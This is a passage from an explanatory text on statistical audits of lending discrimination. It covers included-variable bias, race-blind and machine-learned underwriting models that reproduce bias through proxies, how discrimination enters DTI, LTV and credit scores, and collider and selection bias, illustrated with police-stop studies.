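If p, t and c are all zero or positive, the lender's contribution is at least the adjusted gap and at most the raw gap. In the first table of invented applicants, that means 2 to 8 points. This range is wide, but it describes the evidence better than either number alone, and the auditor could narrow it by checking a sample of files against the original pay stubs.

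The range depends on its assumptions. If Black applicants at some lender truly had lower DTIs than White applicants, t would be negative and the raw gap could understate the discrimination. Omitted-variable bias, for example from missing data on cash reserves, can make both ends of the range wrong.

### Included-variable bias

Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, calls a related problem included-variable bias and illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court first recognised liability for disparate impact. The employer had required a high school diploma, which Black workers were less likely to have. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer may not use such a practice if it excludes Black workers and is unrelated to job performance.

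A statistician studying the company's hiring might control for whether each applicant has a diploma. Black and White applicants with diplomas would do equally well, and nobody without a diploma would get the job. Ayres argued in a talk, reported by Hutchins in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, that such a study would find no separate effect of race, even though the diploma rule was the practice in dispute.

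Controlling for neighbourhood hides redlining in the same way. Suppose a lender refuses every loan in one district because of its residents' race and approves all other applications. If 400 of its 1,000 Black applicants and 50 of its 1,000 White applicants want to buy in that district, it denies 40% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants, a gap of 35 percentage points. An auditor who controls for neighbourhood finds no gap, because both groups have a denial rate of 100% inside the district and 0% outside it.

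The diplomas and addresses in these two cases were accurate, and both were settled before the employer or lender met the applicant, so a rule based on timing would classify them as good controls. The mediator problem in the overtime example arises because the audited lender changed the recorded value, which makes it a tainted variable. A diploma or an address can be untainted and still fail to justify the decision, which is a separate reason to leave it out of the controls.

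| | The factor can justify a denial | The factor cannot justify a denial |
|---|---|---|
| The record is accurate | DTI calculated from all of the applicant's income | The diploma in *Griggs*; the neighbourhood in redlining |
| The lender's discrimination changed the record | DTI with overtime left out for Black applicants | A loan officer's low rating of a Black applicant's "attitude" |

The remedies also differ, because a debt-to-income ratio that leaves out overtime has an error to correct and an address does not. An auditor should want to correct the ratio and then keep it as a control, since people who truly owe too much for their income are worse risks.

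Whether to control for an accurate but unjustified factor depends on whether the audit tests for disparate treatment or disparate impact. If an employer applied a diploma rule evenly and adopted it for reasons unrelated to race, controlling for the diploma is correct in a test for disparate treatment, because it shows that the employer treated Black and White applicants with the same education alike. In a test for disparate impact, the same control removes the effect of the rule being challenged. In redlining, the lender picks the district because of race, so controlling for neighbourhood can hide intentional discrimination as well.

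Ayres applied the idea to traffic stops by the Los Angeles police. According to Hutchins, the analysts hired by the department had controlled for the officer's age, sex, complaints and commendations. These may well influence what happens at a stop, but an officer's complaint record is no reason to search a driver. With these controls, officers were about 4% more likely to ask Hispanic drivers than White drivers for permission to search them, a difference that chance could explain. Without the controls, the difference was about 16%, which chance could not plausibly explain. The equivalent in lending would be controlling for the individual loan officer. If the harshest loan officers handle most of the Black applicants, that control removes from the result the harm done by assigning applicants to them.

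### The case against dropping controls

Bornholz and Heckman (2004), in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, criticize Ayres's approach. They quote him as writing that a test for disparate impact must deliberately leave out nonracial variables to see whether those variables produced the disparity. They reply that such a test shows only that two groups differ, without identifying the source of the difference or establishing whether a trait is legitimate to consider. In practice, they say, it shifts the burden of proof to the defendant before the plaintiff has shown much.

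Ayres imagined a kidney transplant programme that excludes patients without a high school diploma, and treated the diploma as something a disparate impact test should omit. Bornholz and Heckman answer that better-educated patients may be better at following the complicated instructions after surgery and noticing changes in their symptoms. A researcher who leaves out the diploma may therefore be ignoring a real medical reason for the exclusion.

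This is a sound objection to leaving out every control, since some people cannot afford the loans they ask for. It is weaker against another version of the test, which Bornholz and Heckman also quote, in which Ayres would keep the variables that reflect a valid justification and omit the others. For a factor that is only partly justified, he proposed limiting how much of the gap it may explain. Someone still has to decide which justifications are valid. Ayres concedes that this takes an independent theory, and a regression cannot provide one.

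*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues) reports that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business objective sufficient to justify disparities in lending outcomes. Courts have rejected appeals to "market forces", such as a borrower's willingness to pay more. By that standard, debt-to-income ratio is a plausible control if it is recorded accurately and helps predict repayment, but controlling for the applicant's neighbourhood needs a much stronger argument.

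### Software that never sees race

Suppose a lender replaces its underwriters with software that uses only credit score, DTI and loan-to-value ratio. Any two applicants with the same inputs get the same decision, whatever their race. An auditor who controls for all three inputs will therefore find a racial gap of zero within every combination of inputs, and any average of those gaps will also be zero.

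The auditor could have predicted this result of zero before collecting any data. As in the race-swapping experiments, it would be the same even if the DTIs were inflated or the designer had searched for the rule that would exclude the most Black applicants. An auditor can get a nonzero figure by modelling the inputs badly, for example by fitting a straight line to DTI when the software has a sharp cut-off at 45%. That figure would reflect the poor fit, since the software still does not use race.

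Coots and colleagues accept that race has no direct effect on the software's decisions, so the zero is correct in that narrow sense. They object that it doesn't show whether the software assesses some groups inaccurately. Their data come from a large online lending platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. On 79,251 loans from 2019, the platform earned about 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, even though the men's loans were riskier. They built their own model from the platform's inputs, leaving out race and sex, and found that it overestimated women's risk. That would explain why women paid too much for their level of risk.

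The same model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, whose loans earned 7.7%, less than those of any other racial group. This error favoured Black borrowers, so a race-blind model's errors do not always harm the group one would expect. An audit that controlled for every input would have missed the errors in both directions.

### Bias that a model learns without seeing ethnicity

Many lenders would build such software from their own past decisions, so any discrimination in those decisions can pass into the software. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) tested this at the OCC by adding a known amount of discrimination to real data.

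Tenev started with 2,067,993 applications from the 2018 HMDA data, all for conventional 30-year loans to buy a home. Lenders had denied 9.5% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 6.2% of the others. He then changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until the group's denial rate had roughly doubled. He changed no other results.

Next, Tenev trained a machine-learning model called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the altered decisions. He gave it the credit score, DTI, loan-to-value ratio, income, property value, type of building, number of units, state and county, but not ethnicity. He set it to deny about the same share of all applicants as were denied in the altered data.

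| | Hispanic or Latino denial rate | Denial rate for others |
|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model trained without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Model trained with ethnicity, then averaged over it | 13.5% | 6.7% |

The model reproduced most of the added gap even though it was not given applicants' ethnicity. Hispanic and Latino applicants differ from others on average in where they buy and in their finances. Because only Hispanic and Latino applicants received the added denials, features common among them now predicted denial, and the model gave those features more weight.

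An auditor could easily catch the altered human decisions. The extra denials hit Hispanic and Latino applicants regardless of credit score or DTI, so they would raise the adjusted gap by roughly 10 points. After the lender installs this model, it denies almost as many Hispanic and Latino applicants as before, but an auditor who controls for all its inputs finds a gap of zero. Tenev warns that although other factors explain the model's predictions perfectly, it would be wrong to conclude that the model, or the decisions it learned from, were unbiased.

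The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. Tenev trained the model with ethnicity included, so that the other features would not act as proxies for it, and then averaged each applicant's predictions over both ethnic categories. Two applicants with the same finances still got the same prediction, but the Hispanic or Latino denial rate fell to 13.5%. Using the more favourable of the two predictions gave nearly the same rate, 13.6%. Tenev takes no position on whether a lender may lawfully use ethnicity this way.

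The added bias was artificial and large, and Tenev notes that whether a particular model would copy a lender's discrimination depends on the data and on how flexible the model is. But the experiment shows that ordinary mortgage data contain enough information about ethnicity for a model to copy it.

In a second version, Tenev imitated redlining. He changed approvals to denials in the census tracts with the largest Hispanic or Latino shares, whatever the applicant's own ethnicity, until he had added as many denials as before. The model's only location data was the county, a much larger area than a tract, but it still learned to deny many of the people affected. Choosing the more favourable prediction now left about two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic or Latino applicants in place, because the lender had turned down everyone in those tracts, so changing an applicant's ethnicity made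 little difference. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity removed far more of them, but a lender would first have to suspect that location was the problem.

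## How discrimination can enter recorded loan features

In the nearly 9 million applications that Bhutta and colleagues studied, Black applicants had a higher average DTI than White applicants (42.8% against 38.0%), a higher average LTV (90.7% against 83.4%) and a lower average credit score (685 against 726). An audit that controls for these features excludes all of those differences from its measure of discrimination, including any part that the lender caused. The auditor therefore needs to know how group differences can enter each feature and who caused them.

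| Route | Feature | Who causes it | Is the recorded figure wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter leaves out or discounts income | DTI | Lender, sometimes under an insurer's or investor's rule | Yes |
| Loan officer does not help document income | DTI | Lender | Yes |
| Loan officer does not suggest paying off a debt | DTI | Lender | No |
| Lender quotes a higher rate or a costlier product | DTI | Lender | No |
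| Appraiser undervalues the house | LTV | Appraiser | Yes |
| Credit file contains little information | Credit score | Mostly earlier lenders | Often, in either direction |
| Employer underpays the applicant | DTI | Employer | No |
| Assessor overvalues the house for tax | DTI | Local government | No |

An auditor might check files against pay stubs to narrow the range of estimates. This would catch overtime that an underwriter ignored, but not advice that a loan officer never gave or a needlessly high rate, because in those cases the recorded DTI is correct even though the lender's conduct raised it.

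### Income the lender does not count

The reporting rules make it hard to detect when an underwriter has ignored some of an applicant's income. Under the CFPB's Regulation C, lenders report the figures they relied on. A lender that calculated DTI by both its own standards and an investor's, for example, reports whichever ratio it used. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) applies the same test to the credit score and the property value, and requires a representative of the lender to certify that the data are accurate. If an underwriter ignored an applicant's overtime and relied on the resulting higher ratio, the lender can truthfully certify that figure.

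Lenders used to discount women's pay openly. Ritter (2012), in *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?*, cites 1982 research documenting that many lenders counted half or less of women's earnings when they assessed a loan. Suppose a couple has monthly debt payments of $2,000, including the new mortgage, and the man earns $3,500 a month and the woman $2,500. Their debt-to-income ratio is 33% if the lender counts both incomes in full, 42% if it counts half of hers, and 57% if it counts none of hers.

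More recently, some lenders and insurers have been accused of counting none of a woman's regular pay while she is on maternity leave. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) announced a settlement with CMG, a company that insures mortgages for credit unions, in *Mortgage Insurance Company Pays $30,000 to Settle Maternity Leave Discrimination Claims*. CMG allegedly had a written policy of ignoring this pay unless the woman returned to work before the loan closed. A credit union had cited CMG's guidelines when it turned down a married couple's refinancing application. The couple received $5,000, and the other $25,000 went to public education about fair lending. Because the rule came from the insurer, an auditor looking only at the credit union's policies could have missed it.

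A year later, HUD (2014) announced a $5 million settlement with Wells Fargo over similar allegations. HUD said it had received 190 maternity leave complaints since 2010 and reached more than 40 earlier settlements, worth nearly $1.5 million in total. The complaint count is not very reliable, because HUD (2017) later reported nearly 150 since 2010. Lenders have a legitimate interest in whether an applicant's income will continue. HUD requires lenders in its Federal Housing Administration (FHA) programme to assess whether a borrower can reasonably be expected to keep paying, but forbids them to ask about future maternity leave.

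Demands for extra proof can have the same effect as a refusal to count income. In 2012 the Justice Department settled with Bank of America over allegations that it had asked applicants who received federal disability insurance for a doctor's letter. The bank agreed to pay $1,000, $2,500 or $5,000 to each eligible applicant, and to have an outside administrator search about 25,000 applications for others. It denied discriminating, and said in the amended consent order that it asked for letters in certain cases because of regulatory or investor requirements. An applicant who cannot or will not produce such a letter may have that income left out of her file, which raises her DTI. If she withdraws instead, Regulation C requires the lender to report no DTI, even if it had already calculated one.

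Other lenders excluded public benefits. The ABA Banking Journal (2015) reported a CFPB warning that one or more institutions had refused to consider income from a federal programme that lets people put housing vouchers toward a mortgage, or had accepted it only for certain loans. The bureau was still checking whether lenders unlawfully excluded certain types of income when it published its 2024 fair lending report (CFPB, 2024).

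These cases show that discrimination can enter recorded loan features this way, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Most ended in settlements, without a court finding. They concern sex, family status, disability and public assistance, not race. Several also involved a policy that an investigator could read. If individual underwriters count overtime for White applicants and overlook it for Black ones, there may be no document to find.

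### Comparing lenders' records with borrowers' own reports

Bhutta and colleagues looked for that kind of unwritten difference when they checked whether lenders understate the incomes of minority borrowers.

The National Survey of Mortgage Originations is a quarterly mail survey of people who recently took out a mortgage. The researchers used its data on loans made from 2013 to 2020. Borrowers report their total annual household income in one of six bands: under $35,000, $35,000–49,000, $50,000–74,000, $75,000–99,000, $100,000–174,000, and $175,000 or more. Because the survey's organisers link each answer to the borrower's mortgage records, the researchers could put the lender's income figure into the same bands and count how often the borrower's answer fell in a higher band than the lender's figure. If lenders leave out more of minority borrowers' income, minority borrowers' answers should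 fall in a higher band more often.

| Borrowers | Number | Own answer in a higher band | Gap from White borrowers, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27,240 | 39% | n/a |
| Black | 2,145 | 38% | −2.1 points |
| Hispanic | 2,610 | 35% | −6.7 points |
| Asian | 1,637 | 33% | −8.6 points |

The last column compares people whose lenders recorded the same income to within $1,000, and adjusts for credit score, LTV, loan amount, county, self-employment and other factors. It leaves out borrowers with recorded incomes of $180,000 or more, who could not have chosen a higher band. All three gaps run in the opposite direction from what we would expect if minority incomes had been understated. The Black–White gap is not statistically significant, with a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −4.6 to +0.4 points. Restricting the sample to borrowers with recorded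 incomes below $100,000 gives similar results.

This is fairly strong evidence that ignored income doesn't explain most of the DTI difference, at least among people who got their loans. For ignored income alone to raise the average DTI from 38.0% to 42.8%, lenders would have to leave out about 11% of Black applicants' income, or roughly $9,000 for someone who earns $80,000. The middle bands are $25,000 wide, so an omission of that size would put around a third of such borrowers in a higher band than their lender recorded. Some of them would have reported a higher band anyway, but the effect should still be many points, and the survey shows none.

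However, people who got their loans are the least likely to have suffered from the practice. In the previous section's overtime example, underwriters ignored the overtime of 100 Black applicants, and the lender denied all 100. None of them would have received this survey, and the lender recorded everyone else's income correctly. The test would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though the lender's treatment of overtime had doubled the Black denial rate. The test is better at detecting a general habit of understating income, which would also affect people who earn enough to be approved anyway, than at detecting mistakes that lead to denials.

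The income measure is also coarse. A lender that records $77,000 for someone who earns $95,000 has left out almost a fifth of her income, but both figures fall in the same band. And the survey asks about the whole household's income, while a lender counts only the income of the people on the loan. A borrower may report a higher band because a spouse who is not on the loan has a job, or because of cash income that no lender could document. If White households have more of this extra income, the difference could hide some understatement of Black borrowers' incomes. Bhutta and colleagues control for whether there is a spouse or partner, but not for what that person earns.

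A national average also can't rule out discrimination by a particular lender. Checking that lender's files against pay stubs would be a better test if the sample included denied applications, but it would still cover only the documents the loan officer asked for.

### Help with documents and debts

A loan officer who is trying to get an application approved will ask about overtime, follow up on a missing tax return, or point out a small debt that is hurting the application. Suppose an applicant earns $6,000 a month and would have monthly debt payments of $2,200. Her DTI would be 36.7%, just above Fannie Mae's basic 36% ceiling for manually underwritten loans. If she pays off a car loan that costs $100 a month, her DTI falls to 35%. An applicant who never hears this suggestion keeps a DTI of 36.7%, calculated from accurate figures.

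If loan officers advise White applicants more often than others on how to lower their debt-to-income ratio (DTI), the lender's conduct has changed DTI. That makes DTI a tainted variable even though it is recorded correctly. This can't be detected in HMDA data, which contain only the final ratio. An auditor with access to the lender's own system could compare DTI when staff first entered the application with DTI at the decision, and check whether it falls more often for one group.

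The available evidence is indirect. Bhutta and colleagues used the same survey to compare borrowers' experiences, controlling for income, credit score, LTV and other characteristics. Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than White borrowers to say they had to redo paperwork because of processing delays (the average for all borrowers was 21%) and 4.5 points more likely to report a postponed closing date (the average was 16%). Hispanic borrowers were 2.8 points more likely than White borrowers to report redoing paperwork. Asian borrowers did not differ significantly from White borrowers on either measure, but they were 11 points less likely to be very satisfied with their lender.

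After controlling for loan features, Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders attributed a substantial share of the remaining denial gap to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Either reason could be a neutral fact about the applicant or the result of worse service. They also cite 2022 research by Frame and others, which found that minority applicants are more likely to complete an application when they work with a minority loan officer. This suggests that the loan officer affects whether an application is completed.

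None of these studies measured DTI as an outcome. They support the claim that some lenders give minority applicants worse service, which could plausibly leave more of those applicants' income undocumented and so raise their recorded DTI. The size of any such increase is unknown.

### The payment on the new loan

The proposed mortgage payment, which counts toward DTI, depends partly on the interest rate the lender offers. A 30-year loan of $240,000 costs about $1,517 a month at 6.5% and $1,597 at 7%. For a borrower who earns $6,000 a month, the higher rate adds $80 to the payment and 1.3 points to her DTI, even though her finances are otherwise the same.

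Lenders can treat applicants differently when they make exceptions to their standard prices. According to Asurity's *CFPB Fall 2021 Supervisory Highlights* (2022), a compliance vendor's summary, CFPB examiners found that lenders may have broken the law by failing to match competitors' offers for Black and female applicants. Managers often required customers to ask for the exception, so people who did not know they could ask would have paid more.

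On average, however, the differences in interest rates are small. In the 2018 and 2019 HMDA data, Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers paid 0.10 percentage points more than White borrowers in the same county on the same application date, and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.12 points more. With controls for loan features, the differences shrank to 0.01 and 0.02 points, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Even without those controls, the differences would add only about 0.3 points to the example borrower's DTI, far less than the 4.8-point difference between Black and White applicants' average DTIs.

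That comparison controls for DTI, which the interest rate affects. Holding DTI fixed could therefore hide part of a real difference in rates, just as it can hide a difference in denials. With effects this small, the distortion is probably small too. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the comparison covers only people who got loans. Regulation C requires lenders to report the interest rate as not applicable for denied or withdrawn applications, so HMDA data cannot show whether a high quote pushed a denied applicant over a DTI limit.

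The choice of loan product can matter more than the rate. If a loan officer steers the same applicant to a loan with mortgage insurance that costs 0.5% of the balance a year, the applicant pays an extra $100 a month and her DTI rises by 1.7 points. FHA loans, which carry such insurance, may also limit the housing payment alone as a share of income, so a higher payment can put an applicant over two limits. Bhutta and colleagues compared the rates of borrowers with the same type of loan, which leaves out any harm from putting people in the wrong type.

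### Appraisals

A low appraisal raises LTV unless the buyer borrows less. If an appraiser values a $300,000 house at $280,000, a buyer who wants to keep her LTV at 80% must reduce her loan from $240,000 to $224,000 and pay another $16,000 in cash. If she does, the data show an ordinary LTV of 80% and no sign of a low appraisal. She now has $16,000 less in reserve, which could count against her, and HMDA data omit reserves.

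*Racial and Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2021), a Freddie Mac study, covers more than 12 million appraisals for home purchases from 2015 to 2020. The appraised value was below the contract price for 12.5% of homes in mostly Black census tracts and 7.4% of homes in mostly White ones. Comparing appraisals with the price a buyer agreed to pay is more informative than simply comparing house values. But the gap does not prove that the appraisers were biased, because some buyers overpay, and an appraiser who then reports a lower value is doing the job properly. The figures also compare neighbourhoods, so they cannot separate the effect of a buyer's race from the effect of where she is buying.

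Appraisers are usually outside professionals, and lenders have limited control over the values appraisers report. Whether a lender should answer for an appraiser's bias depends on the legal question behind the audit. But a lender does control how it responds to a low appraisal. If its staff order a second valuation for White applicants and tell Black applicants to find more cash, they create a difference in loan-to-value ratios even if every appraiser was impartial. An auditor could not see this in the data, because lenders report only the value they relied on.

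### Credit scores with less information behind them

The lender has less influence over the credit score, which usually comes from an outside company. The main concern with credit scores is that they are less accurate for some groups than for others.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this by combining credit reports on 50 million anonymous consumers with property records and a marketing company's data on people's backgrounds. They tested how well one widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted whether mortgage applicants would later default. Refused applicants had no mortgage to default on, so for them the study looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on other debts were highly correlated with mortgage defaults.

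Blattner and Nelson measured the score's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who does not. A score with no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income applicants than for others. In a separate statistical model of how lenders decide, they estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants' scores.

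The difference in the scoring model's accuracy between groups came mostly from the data in the credit files. Some people have had few loans or have only a short history of borrowing, so their files give the model little information. Training a separate model for each group hardly reduced the difference, even with advanced machine-learning methods. Differences in what the files contained, including how many loans and years they covered, explained roughly half of it. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default.

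Random error makes some scores too high and others too low, so the 41-point gap in average scores could be entirely real even if individual scores are unreliable. But people whose scores are too low lose loans that they would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise would reduce the disparities in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the added approvals of minority applicants would go to people who would have been efficient to lend to in the first place.

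This estimate depends on a model's assumptions about what lenders know and how risk is distributed, so it deserves less confidence than the measured difference in AUC. But it describes a harm that the standard audit regression can't detect. If two applicants with a score of 650 get the same decision, the auditor finds no difference in treatment, even though the score predicts risk less accurately for one applicant than for the other. If a lender responded by trusting Black applicants' scores less because of their race, that would be disparate treatment, and controlling for the score would not hide it.

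An auditor can't correct a noisy score by going back to the file, as she can with ignored overtime, because the missing information is about loans the person never had. Some of those loans may be missing because lenders refused them, and Blattner and Nelson point out that unequal access to credit in one period becomes unequal information in the next. The audited lender could itself have contributed by wrongly denying the same person five years ago. An audit of this year's decisions would take the resulting score as given.

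### Pay and property taxes

DTI also reflects decisions by people outside lending. Suppose an employer pays a Black worker $5,400 a month for a job that pays her White colleagues $6,000. If each of them owes $2,000 a month in debt payments, her DTI is 37% and theirs is 33%. Ritter notes that discrimination in employment, education and housing can affect an applicant's creditworthiness by reducing income, making it less stable, or lowering home values. Bhutta and colleagues say that the differences in risk they control for come at least partly from discrimination elsewhere or from historical inequality.

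The experimental evidence is clearer on hiring than on pay. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically White names got about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. Being turned down for jobs presumably lowers a person's earnings, but the experiment did not follow anyone's income, so we can't use it to calculate how much of a particular applicant's debt-to-income ratio is due to discrimination.

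Property tax is a less obvious cause. It counts toward DTI as part of the monthly housing payment, and it depends on the value a local assessor assigns to the house. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, compared assessments with market prices for 118 million US homes. Within the same tax jurisdiction, Black and Hispanic residents paid 10% to 13% more tax relative to their homes' value. On a tax bill of $300 a month, that is an extra $30 to $39, or about half a percentage point of DTI for someone who earns $6,000 a month.

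Part of the reason is that assessments reflect a neighbourhood's qualities less than market prices do, so assessors overvalue homes where prices are low. The other part is that minority homeowners were less likely to appeal against their assessments, and less likely to win when they did.

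## Colliders and selected samples

In the linear case, controlling for DTI left the direct effect of race intact only because the unmeasured influences on DTI and on denial were assumed to be unrelated. That assumption fails if a trait the auditor cannot see affects both DTI and denial. Job stability is a plausible example. Irregular pay can lead a lender to count less income, which raises DTI, and an underwriter may also worry about the job itself. HMDA data omit time in the current job.

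If race affects DTI as well, DTI is a collider:

race → DTI ← job stability → denial

Holding DTI fixed opens this path. Among people with the same DTI, race is correlated with job stability, so the adjusted gap reflects both. Controlling for DTI can therefore distort even the estimate of race's direct effect.

### An example with job stability

Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply for loans, and half of each group have stable jobs. Everyone with a stable job has a low DTI. Among those without one, half of the White applicants and none of the Black applicants have a low DTI. The lender ignores DTI. It denies 30% of White applicants without stable jobs and none of those with them. For Black applicants, both denial rates are 10 percentage points higher.

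| Applicants | White denials | Black denials | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low DTI | 75 of 750 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 0 points |
| High DTI | 75 of 250 (30%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 10 points |
| All | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 10 points |

The raw gap of 10 points correctly measures the penalty, because the two groups have equally stable jobs. But among low-DTI applicants the gap is zero. All the Black applicants in that band have stable jobs, while a third of the White applicants do not, and the extra denials this causes among White applicants offset the penalty. Averaging the gaps in the two DTI bands, weighted by the number of Black applicants in each, gives 5 points, half the true figure. An ordinary regression that adjusts for DTI band gives about 3.6.

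In the earlier overtime example, controlling for DTI hid discrimination that operated through DTI. Here the lender ignores DTI, yet controlling for it still hides half of the direct penalty. An auditor who knew each applicant's job stability could avoid this error by comparing applicants with the same job stability. The gap is 10 points among both stable and unstable applicants.

With other numbers, adjusting for DTI exaggerates discrimination. Suppose applicants with unstable jobs are cautious and ask for small loans, so all of them have a low DTI. Half of the White applicants with stable jobs also have a low DTI, but none of the Black applicants with stable jobs do. The lender follows the same rule as before, so the true penalty and the raw gap are still 10 points. In the low-DTI band, it now denies 150 of 750 White applicants (20%) and 200 of 500 Black applicants (40%). In the high-DTI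 band, it denies none of the 250 White applicants and 50 of the 500 Black applicants (10%). The gaps are 20 and 10 points, and their weighted average is 15.

The error in each band is the trait's effect on denial multiplied by the difference between the groups in how common the trait is. For the low-DTI band, that is 30 × (0 − 1/3) = −10 points in the first example and 30 × (1 − 2/3) = +10 points in the second. An auditor who has no data on the trait knows neither its effect nor how much more common it is in one group, so can't tell from the adjusted gap which way it is wrong. In the second example, the adjusted gap is larger than the whole effect of race, so it isn't a lower bound on that effect.

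### Mediator, collider or both

Real lenders use DTI. Suppose the lender in the first example also adds 20 percentage points to the denial rate of anyone with a high DTI. Half of the Black applicants and a quarter of the White applicants have a high DTI, so the new rule raises the raw gap from 10 points to 15. The gaps at equal DTI are still 0 and 10 points, or 5 on average.

The table compares this case with the original example and with a third lender, whose applicants' DTI has nothing to do with job stability.

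| Role of DTI | Arrows | Raw gap | Direct effect | Gap at equal DTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | race → DTI → denial | 15 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Collider | race → DTI ← job stability → denial | 10 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Both | all of these | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points |

Controlling for DTI gives the direct effect if DTI is only a mediator, while leaving it out gives the direct effect if it is only a collider. Realistically, DTI is both, since lenders use it and many unrecorded facts about a person's finances affect it. Neither approach then works, because the raw gap includes the indirect effect and the adjusted gap has the collider error. Splitting the gap into direct and indirect effects requires, among other conditions, data on job stability as well as DTI.

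### Police records as a precedent

A study restricted to approved loans holds approval fixed at "yes", so it can open a path just as a control can. The clearest analysis of this problem concerns the police. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, examined studies that use records of police stops to find out whether officers use more force against minority civilians. The records contain only people whom officers stopped. Race can affect who gets stopped, and so can an officer's suspicion, which also affects the use of force:

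race → stop ← suspicion → force

They imagine officers who stop White civilians only for a serious crime such as assault, but stop non-White civilians whatever they are doing. Suppose officers see 100 assaults and 400 minor offences by White civilians, and the same numbers by Black civilians. Regardless of race, they use force in 30% of assault stops and 5% of stops for minor offences. They therefore use force on 30 of the 100 White civilians they stop (30%) and 50 of the 500 Black civilians they stop (10%). In the stop records, there appears to be a 20-point bias against White civilians, although both groups behaved the same way and officers used force on more Black civilians.

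Under four assumptions, Knox and colleagues show that the comparison of stopped people understates discrimination whenever officers make any racially discriminatory stops of minority civilians:

- The records include every use of force.
- Officers never stop a White person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only minority civilians.
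- Apart from race, the encounters that officers have with each group are comparable, given the controls.

Controlling for the circumstances of the encounter does not remove the error, because the error arises after the encounter begins, when officers choose whom to stop.

The correction for stopped minority civilians is simple:

effect of race on force = gap in the records + ρ × rate of force against stopped White civilians

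Here ρ is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been White. In the invented numbers, ρ is 400 out of 500, or 0.8, so the effect is −20 + 0.8 × 30 = 4 points. This is correct because officers used force on 50 of the 500 Black civilians they stopped and would have used it on 30 of them had they been White, a difference of 20 people, or 4% of those stopped.

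Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. They couldn't estimate ρ from stop records, so they took it from earlier research. One study of stops and prior arrests implied a value of 0.32 for Black civilians. Another found that stops of White people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often (3.8% against 2.5%), which implied a value of at least 0.34. With the correction, they attributed 39% of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians to discrimination, or about 307,000 incidents in which officers at least laid hands on someone, compared with about 10% without it. A later *Corrigendum* (2026) fixed a coding error in the value of ρ used for one table, which changed the table's figures only slightly.

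In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) measure the effect of race across all encounters, including those that end without a stop. They multiply the ratio of force rates among stopped people by a factor for how overrepresented minority civilians are among stops. In the invented example, the ratio of force rates is 10% / 30%, or one-third. Black civilians are five times as likely to be stopped, so their overall risk of force is 5/3 that of White civilians, which matches the 50 and 30 incidents.

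In New York, the ratio for Black and White civilians rose from 1.29 to at least 13.6. The larger figure measures something broader than the first, because it combines discrimination in stops with discrimination in the use of force. It is also very rough. Nobody records how often police see people of each race, so Zhao and colleagues used population and survey data, and these headline estimates don't control for location or behaviour. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of population figures because police often stop people who live elsewhere.

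### The dispute over the police result

Gaebler and colleagues developed their two-stage framework partly to answer this argument. They simulated a town where officers discriminate in arrests to show that a biased first decision need not bias a study of the second. A researcher with all the information that prosecutors used could still measure the prosecutors' discrimination accurately, but one who lacked the officers' reports could not.

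Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that the framework's main condition, subset ignorability, is hard to defend for police use of force. It holds if there is no discrimination in stops, or if no unmeasured factor affects both the stop and the use of force. Otherwise, several errors must cancel exactly, which they call a "knife-edge" case. The same officer usually makes both decisions, so an unrecorded suspicion is likely to influence both.

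The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Gaebler and colleagues accept that their framework suits separate decision makers better than a single officer. But even separate departments can respond to the same unrecorded fact. A loan officer may encourage someone to apply because of her large cash reserves, and the underwriter may approve her for the same reason. An auditor with only HMDA data would then have the problem that Knox and colleagues describe.

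The note *Bias both ways* challenges the claim that selection always hides discrimination. It describes two types of police officer.

| Officers | Stop White civilians | Stop minority civilians | Use force on stopped White civilians | Use force on stopped minority civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 50% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Lazy and violent | 10% | 20% | 10% | 90% |

If violent and diligent officers each have half of the encounters with each group, officers use force on 37.5% of the minority civilians they stop and 10% of the White civilians they stop, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. The true direct effect of race on force among stopped people is 25 points. The recorded gap is larger than this effect because violent officers are twice as likely to stop a minority civilian as a White one, while diligent officers are only a fifth more likely to. Violent officers therefore make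 25% of minority stops and 17% of White stops.

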